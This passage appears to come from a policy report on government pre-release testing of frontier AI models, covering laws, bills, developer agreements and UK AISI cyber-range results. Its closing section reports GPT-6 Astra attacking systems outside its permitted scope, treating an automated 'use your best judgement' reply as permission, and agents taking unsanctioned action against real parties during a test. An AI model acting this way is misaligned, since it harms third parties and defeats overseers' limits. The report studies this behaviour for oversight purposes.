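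The filing process works as approval, because a company that needs a filing number can't lawfully open its service without one. The Measures allow officials to order corrections or suspend a service, and other Chinese laws on data and cybersecurity provide further penalties.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process, 238 of them that year. Approval was therefore fairly common, but the lists don't show how many companies applied, gave up or changed their product to get through, or how long each applicant waited. The Measures set no time limit for officials.

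Baidu's Ernie Bot gives some idea of the possible delay. The company presented the chatbot on 16 March 2023 and at first let in only invited users and business customers. It opened the service to everyone 168 days later, on 31 August, the day it announced that it had approval. Several other Chinese developers opened theirs on the same day. Official approval therefore determined the date of the public launch, but the 168 days don't measure how long the filing took, because the government was still writing the rules for most of that time and Baidu was also improving the product.

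China's process is the clearest example of compulsory approval for generative AI, but it mostly tests for different dangers than the ones CAISI and UK AISI focus on. Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot tells its users, so a model could meet the refusal targets and still be very good at finding software flaws.

### American states require disclosure and, in Illinois, audits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

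By the time it releases a model, a developer must publish a report on it that covers basics such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and of the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They don't have to submit the model itself, and the office has no power to delay or block a release.

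SB 53 can still affect a release through a developer's own promises, because a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company promises in its framework to add a particular filter before selling any model with strong hacking abilities, it breaks state law by launching such a model without the filter. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can weaken the promise later if it publishes the change and its reasons.

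New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027. From then on, they must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

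Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed as SB 315 and enacted in July 2026, requires developers to publish a framework and undergo third-party audits. According to Mills, the law's disclosure duties start on 1 January 2027. Auditors can find that a company skipped a test it had promised to do, but they can't block the release of its next model.

Two more California bills concern outside review of AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 provided for state-designated private bodies that could certify a developer's safety practices. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be better protected in some lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 provided for a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither version required a certificate or an audit before release.

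California, New York and Illinois require disclosure, and Illinois also requires audits, but none requires approval. California may go further. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order to advance independent oversight and explore an AI "kill switch", a means of shutting down a dangerous system. The state laws also face federal opposition. Mills notes that President Trump created a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws his administration considers onerous.

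It is hard to tell whether these laws have changed any launch. Leading developers were publishing system cards and safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so a report published on launch day in 2026 might have appeared without the law.

### New York's testing program

In November 2026 Hochul also launched what Engadget calls the first state-run AI testing program in the country. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University is responsible for the work. More than 80 scientists from the state will contribute, using computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private organisations. They will test advanced systems, study the risks and give public officials evidence for their decisions.

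The center can study only what companies disclose publicly. Engadget notes that the RAISE Act will force companies to disclose more but won't give the center's scientists access to unreleased models. A company could therefore launch a model before the center sees it.

The program may still influence later releases. If the scientists find that a filter on one model is easy to defeat, the developer may strengthen it for the next. State officials can also compare the results with the company's own report. The scientists don't need the developer's permission to test a public model, so a company can't avoid testing by declining to cooperate, as it can with CAISI and UK AISI before a launch.

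### The American AI Security Act

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, already wanted compulsory testing when Trump signed the voluntary June order. In a statement his office published that day, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he called the order a step in the right direction but said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth".

He announced his own bill on 18 September. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, he formally introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. Some reports, including Mills's and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, treated the September announcement as the bill's introduction.

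The bill would have the Commerce Department work with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials to write regulations for "covered foundation models". A developer would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and launch plans before first releasing it, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. Reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This range of risks is broader than in the June order, whose benchmark measures only hacking.

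The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after implementing the agency's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

Suppose a company hands over a model on 1 March and the period starts that day. The NSA has until 31 March, or 30 April with the extension. If it finishes in time and recommends a stronger filter, the company generally has to install the filter before launching. If it hasn't finished by 30 April, the company may launch without one.

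This makes the bill close to licensing, since officials could block a release by recommending changes that the developer hasn't made. It differs from a full licence because the developer may release the model if officials don't respond by the deadline. The deadline protects developers from an agency that stalls, but the strength of the review would depend on the NSA's staff. If six companies submitted models in the same month, the agency might have to choose which ones to examine properly, and the rest could go on sale unexamined.

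The "recommendations" could range from blocking one type of request, which would be a small change, to keeping the model from the general public, which would restrict who can use it. MeriTalk's account doesn't explain who would settle a dispute over whether a developer had done enough, or whether the developer could appeal.

This bill would affect a frontier model's release in the United States more directly than any other measure in the table. It could change the release date, who can use the model and what safeguards it has, and the government would no longer need the developer's agreement to test it.

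### Rival federal bills

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a testing program run by the Energy Department, but would not require the systems to pass. Developers would also have to hand over material on request, which could include code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these duties, and a violation would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

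Hawley's program would give each developer a formal report on the risks found. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, but they could still release one that did badly. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test. It treats publishing an open-source system as deployment, so developers of open models would have to take part before putting the weights online. Within 360 days of the law's enactment, the Energy Secretary would recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

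The FRONTIER Act relies on private reviewers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9925*, 2026). It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill's text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan as *The FRONTIER Act*, requires a licence for the reviewers but not for the model itself. The reviewers would assess whether a very large developer's framework, governance and risk controls were adequate.

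The bill grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, which the two representatives released in June. The draft would have required developers to publish a report on each new model no later than its release, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that these duties largely mirror those in the state laws. The draft's main disclosure requirements would therefore have added little for a company already complying with SB 53.

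The FRONTIER Act would add an emergency power that the state laws lack. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Officials could use this power before a release, but they would first need to know about the danger, and the bill doesn't require government testing of every new model.

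Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

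The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers the system to others, the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A newly launched model would not meet that threshold, however dangerous it was. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered a breach that began in an internal test with an unreleased model. In that breach, which became public two days before the bill was introduced, an agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

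Two proposals share the name SAFE AI Act. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed one in July that would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models. On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the other, which would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency. It would also create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

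A few proposals would require government approval. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them. The companies would also need a charter to operate, and those worth $1 billion or more would have to get it from Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is a framework, not an introduced bill, and doesn't define an AI company.

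The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. Crowell & Moring lists the ability to accelerate AI research as one of the bill's criteria for superintelligence. That criterion might cover coding models already on sale if a court read it broadly and apart from the others.

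The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a December 2024 bill in Congress, would have set up a federal office to review models for national-security risks and prohibited the deployment of risky ones. AGORA lists the bill as defunct.

By contrast, the House Science Committee's June 2026 draft, *AI Standards and Innovation*, would keep testing voluntary. A government director would set up a process for companies to enter voluntary agreements on evaluating frontier systems, which would put arrangements like CAISI's into law.

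Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a system in which developers test their models, publish reports and submit to regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. To block a release, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

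That threshold is much higher than the one in Gottheimer's bill, under which an NSA recommendation could be enough to hold back a release. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the outline includes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and government authority to block models deemed unsafe. It also suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait could apply even to models the company never planned to sell.

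None of these bills had become law by early December, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before then. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may continue without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her new version would override only weaker state laws, while the original would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

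Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, but to enact a bill they will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Gottheimer's bill has a Republican co-sponsor, which may help, but its central requirement is the kind of compulsory preclearance that Trump's June order expressly does not authorise.

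## Which developers take part, and what their release documents disclose

Five American companies have testing agreements with CAISI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave models to UK AISI in 2026. UK AISI publishes only some of its results, and the American government has given a total for CAISI's tests without naming the models. Outsiders therefore have to assemble the record from launch documents, ministers' statements and press reports.

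### The companies with agreements

| Company | Agreement with CAISI | Known dealings with UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Announced in August 2024, renegotiated by May 2026 | Promised access in 2023; the institute tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before release |
| **Anthropic** | Announced in August 2024, renegotiated by May 2026 | Promised access in 2023; the institute tested several Claude models before release, but not Mythos 5.1 |
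| **Google DeepMind** | Announced in May 2026 | Google promised access in 2023; the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 |
| **Microsoft** | Announced in May 2026 | Promised access in 2023 |
| **xAI** | Announced in May 2026 | Supported government testing at the Bletchley summit in 2023 |

The American column is based on NIST announcements, so there is little doubt about who has signed. The British column includes both promises and actual tests, and a 2023 promise doesn't show that a company handed over a particular model three years later. The best evidence is for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies described the work in September 2025 and the AI Security Institute confirmed it the same day.

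Meta does not take part in government review before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded in May that every major American frontier developer now did, which is true only if Meta isn't counted as one.

A company can have an agreement with CAISI while in conflict with other parts of the government. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement during a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were still open in May, and President Trump wanted federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as CAISI director after four days, and Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic.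 A developer in that position may cooperate with government testers for reasons that have little to do with safety.

### Meta, Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developers

NIST's May announcement doesn't list Meta or Amazon as a partner. At Bletchley in 2023, both companies and the French developer Mistral supported the idea of government testing. All three signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including evaluations by their home governments. They didn't promise to give any government a particular model before its release.

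Meta has since signed the White House Accord, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. Under the Accord, companies hire auditors to do the evaluations, so Meta's signature doesn't show that it gives CAISI its unreleased models. Meta may still do so even though it isn't on NIST's list, since a company can let officials test one model without a standing agreement.

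Mistral has to meet the EU's requirements for any model with systemic risk that it sells in the EU, whatever it agrees with the UK or US government. Chinese developers need approval at home before they open most chatbots to the public. NIST's list of partners includes no Chinese company, though one, Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments.

Western governments can still test many Chinese models, because developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights. CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in September 2025, for example. Testers who download the weights don't need the developer's consent and can keep the model for as long as they like. But they get it at the same time as everyone else, so their findings can't affect that release.

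### Seven launches and what is known about them

The table includes only launches between April and November 2026 for which a developer, an official or a news report has described dealings with government testers. Governments may also have tested models that aren't listed.

| Launch | Government tester | Before release? | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos Preview** (April) | Unnamed "government organizations"; Britain later named UK AISI | Yes | Tests covered hacking, loss of control, weapons and manipulation |
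| **Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5** (June) | UK AISI | Yes | Tests covered hacking, safeguards, the model's behaviour and its reasoning |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** (September) | American bodies, according to press reports | Not by UK AISI | Anthropic gave the model only to American organisations at first |
| **GPT-6 Astra** (September) | UK AISI | Yes | The institute has published hacking tests with the cyber safeguards off |
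| **Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna** (September) | Unclear | Unclear | The White House reportedly wanted American tests first |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** (September) | UK AISI | Unclear | Tests were under way on 12 October |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** (November) | UK AISI | Yes, according to OpenAI | The institute tested hacking with the cyber safeguards off |

Government testers had the model before release in four of the seven cases. In one case UK AISI did not, and in the other two the public statements don't make clear whether testers had it. UK AISI's work is also much easier to track than CAISI's, partly because British ministers often mention it.

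The amount of detail varies even within one company. Anthropic covers outside testing of Mythos Preview in a single paragraph of the system card, which lists four risk areas and states that the results went into the company's overall risk assessment. It doesn't identify the government bodies, give the length of their access or separate their findings from other outside testers' findings. Anthropic first gave its staff wide access to the model on 24 February and announced it in early April, so testers had about six weeks at most, unless they got access before the staff did.

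Anthropic also says in the card that it gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners because, in its own tests, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. According to a footnote, Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction. Government testers may have seen the same thing and agreed with the restriction, or even pressed for it, but the company's explanation doesn't mention them. It therefore doesn't show whether the government's tests affected the launch.

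Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published two months later, discloses much more about UK AISI. It has four sections on the institute's work, which cover tests of the model's hacking ability, attacks on its safeguards, tests of its general behaviour, and how well its written reasoning lets a person monitor it. Together they take up roughly eight of the document's more than 300 pages. According to Parallel Parliament, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a few organisations that had access to Mythos and Fable before release.

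The best information on OpenAI's newest models comes from their tester, the AI Security Institute. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) states that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during the tests. The tests also covered the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*, OpenAI confirmed that the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The company added that it launched the model with tighter protections against riskier hacking requests, and that users must pass an extra security check to get wider access. In that account, OpenAI doesn't attribute the protections to the institute's tests, so it may have planned them regardless.

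### What a system card can and can't show

A system card is good evidence that a test took place, and sometimes of what the testers found, because the government body it names could publicly contradict a false claim. It is much weaker evidence of what didn't happen, because the company decides what to include.

If a system card doesn't mention a government reviewer, that is weak evidence that none took part. The Mythos Preview system card did not disclose UK AISI's involvement. The British government did so on 15 April in its *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which used the institute's findings to warn companies about a new generation of hacking tools. If ministers hadn't wanted to send that warning, the institute's involvement might not have become public.

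California's SB 53 makes complete silence about outside evaluators harder, but a company can describe their involvement without publishing everything they found.

Developers also bargain over what outside testers may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over outside reviewers' publications because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report cited in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. These reviewers were private organisations, but a government tester that depends on a company's consent faces a similar problem.

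Anthropic has published terms for three levels of outside access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. At the middle level they get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can demand some redactions. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, is the only evaluator at the top level. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

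Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what the company removed, so readers can find out when something is missing. System cards normally include no such warning about government findings.

### How companies score on their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they kept the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration negotiated, which include outside testing. They wrote a detailed scoring guide for each commitment and awarded points for behaviour the companies had publicly disclosed.

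OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Because the weights are their most valuable files, those 11 companies probably do protect them but don't publish enough about their security to earn points. Testing scores may have the same problem, since a company that gives every model to CAISI without publicizing it could score lower than one that gives officials a single model and writes about it at length.

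The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks outside experts to grade developers in its *AI Safety Index*. The experts review public documents and the companies' survey answers, and they consider many factors, including testing by outsiders before release. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C-, and Meta and xAI each got a D. The Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. Only the top three of the seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks.

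These grades depend partly on the experts' judgment, and the institute has its own views about how cautious companies should be. Both studies predate the 2026 agreements, so xAI's low grade is weak evidence of what the company has done since it signed with CAISI. The studies still suggest that developers differ widely in what they disclose, even when they have made similar promises.

### The American request to test first

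In September 2026 it became clear that UK AISI's access depended on the US government as well as on the developers. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that similar American organisations did get access. It says the institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials were worried that American technology companies were becoming more protectionist in general.

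Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic offers for general use with stricter safeguards on biology and hacking. UK AISI could therefore test Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but it did not have access to Mythos 5.1, which answers more of the dangerous requests.

Anthropic partly explained this in its launch post, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. The company said the model was available only to a group of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. Henry de Zoete, director of UK AISI, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month that, as Anthropic had made clear, no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

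On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interprets the request as covering Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched two days earlier. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

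A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That may be true if the policy concerned only the order of testing, since UK AISI had tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release that year. But it doesn't explain why British officials were surprised in September.

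Even a rule that only sets the order in which governments test a model could leave UK AISI with too little time. If a developer sets aside 35 days for government testing before a launch and American officials use the first 30, UK AISI has five days left. It estimates that even automated tests take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, so it would have to skip most of the work or ask the developer to delay the launch.

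Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The British government said that UK AISI continued to work closely with both companies and with Washington. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites Mythos 5.1 as evidence that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request. That is plausible, because Anthropic was already coordinating access with American officials when it launched the model. But none of these reports dates the request, so it may have come after Anthropic's decision. There is no similar evidence that OpenAI held a model back.

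The public dispute lasted a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House had ordered the companies to cut off access, whereas most other reports describe a request. No public document shows that the White House used a legal power to cut off the institute.

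The next day, Narayan said that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Google had announced that model on 30 September, so his statement doesn't show that the institute had it before the first users did. He didn't say whether British testers would still have to wait for American testers to finish. Asked if the access would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

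The institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November, which suggests that OpenAI, at least, did provide the access. It is not known whether Anthropic ever gave British testers Mythos 5.1.

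## What government testers have found, and how far the tests can be trusted

Government testers have found that some frontier models can take over simulated company networks without human help. They have also found weaknesses in developers' safeguards, and the developers say they fixed several of these weaknesses. Most of the published evidence comes from UK AISI, because CAISI stopped publishing its own model assessments in 2026.

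### How a test is done

The testers and the developer first agree on access. For its recent hacking tests, UK AISI received the models with their cyber classifiers turned off. These filters detect and block dangerous requests and answers.

The testers then choose tasks. For hacking, UK AISI has a set of 95 small tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In a typical task, the model must find a hidden string of characters by exploiting a flaw in a program or website. The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps, and a model can fail there even if it has the skills for each step.

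Testers give the model software tools and a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. Scores usually rise with a larger budget because the model can try more approaches. Testers repeat each task because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. They also give the tasks to older models for comparison.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares models with people by using the time experts need for each task. The institute timed experts on over a third of its small tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a chosen success rate. With 2.5 million tokens per task, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

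In February 2026 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted. It is hard to tell how much better, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models outperformed PhD-level experts in biology and chemistry at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These tests measure knowledge and advice, and someone would still have to do the laboratory work.

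Before UK AISI publishes a capability result, its staff read the records of the test runs to check that the model didn't cheat. UK AISI also shares the findings with the developer.

The public usually sees test results only after a model's launch, as it did with the summary of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet tests in 2024. The American and British institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release that year, and UK AISI published the report on 18 December, about two weeks after the release. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the best models of 2024 could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

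### Breaking into simulated networks

UK AISI's best-known cyber range is The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. The institute estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

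Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the equipment, so the failure doesn't show whether it could attack the equipment itself.

Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's May account, although Digital Watch's report on the institute's earlier assessment gives 2 of 10.

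Both ranges are small networks without defenders, and the models began with access to them. The institute therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on cyber defence, helped review the range's security. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research systems. Unlike the earlier ranges, whose builders planted weaknesses for an attacker to find, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route.

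The institute spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

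| Model | Range | Successful runs | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos Preview, first version** | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| **Claude Mythos Preview, newer version** | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| **GPT-5.5** | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| **Claude Mythos Preview, newer version** | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
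| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate how far a success rate measured in a few attempts may be from the true one. If a model succeeds in a share p of n attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, this gives a success rate of 0.36 plus or minus 0.25. The first version of Mythos Preview might therefore finish the range anywhere from about one time in nine to more than half the time.

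The intervals for the two versions overlap a lot. If the versions were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would still happen about 37% of the time. The results on The Last Ones alone therefore don't establish that the newer version is better, let alone twice as good. It probably is better, because it also solved Cooling Tower, which the first version never did.

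The difference between the models is much clearer on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so even five failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol would make luck a very unlikely explanation.

These intervals cover only the luck of repeated runs. They don't tell anyone how closely a range resembles a real company's network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which Zero Energy was easier than a well-defended network:

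- it had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack;
- some of Windows' built-in protections were off, because they didn't work well in the simulation;
- a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first.

The simulated network also had no real users and, unlike most organisations today, didn't rely on cloud services. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. They also don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he said that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, and urged companies to improve their defences.

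### Attacks outside the permitted targets

A capability test measures whether a model can do what the testers ask. UK AISI also checks whether a model does dangerous things nobody asked for. The clearest published example is its September report on GPT-6 Astra, which it tested, again, with the cyber classifiers off.

GPT-6 Astra was supposed to stay within set limits during a security test, but in some runs it attacked simulated software projects outside them. These were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

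If each model had 48 runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages, GPT-6 Astra would have completed 14 attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol 3. The Wilson intervals would then be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. The difference between these two models is therefore better supported than the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

The institute also tried clearer instructions, which permitted attacks only on the listed, local systems. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as a yes. In some of these cases, it noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A less ambiguous reply might have prevented some attacks, but GPT-6 Astra's behaviour under the clearer instructions suggests that it wouldn't have prevented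 all of them.

Something similar had happened outside a simulation in 2026, when AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute described the behaviour as sustained and new. OpenAI says the institute identified 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest involved another developer's models.

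The institute had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, but it intended them to attack only the simulated networks. On 1 October it published an account of how it had made its testing environment more secure. The Zero Energy runs took place without internet access, which makes the tests safer but a little less realistic.

### Weak safeguards that developers repaired

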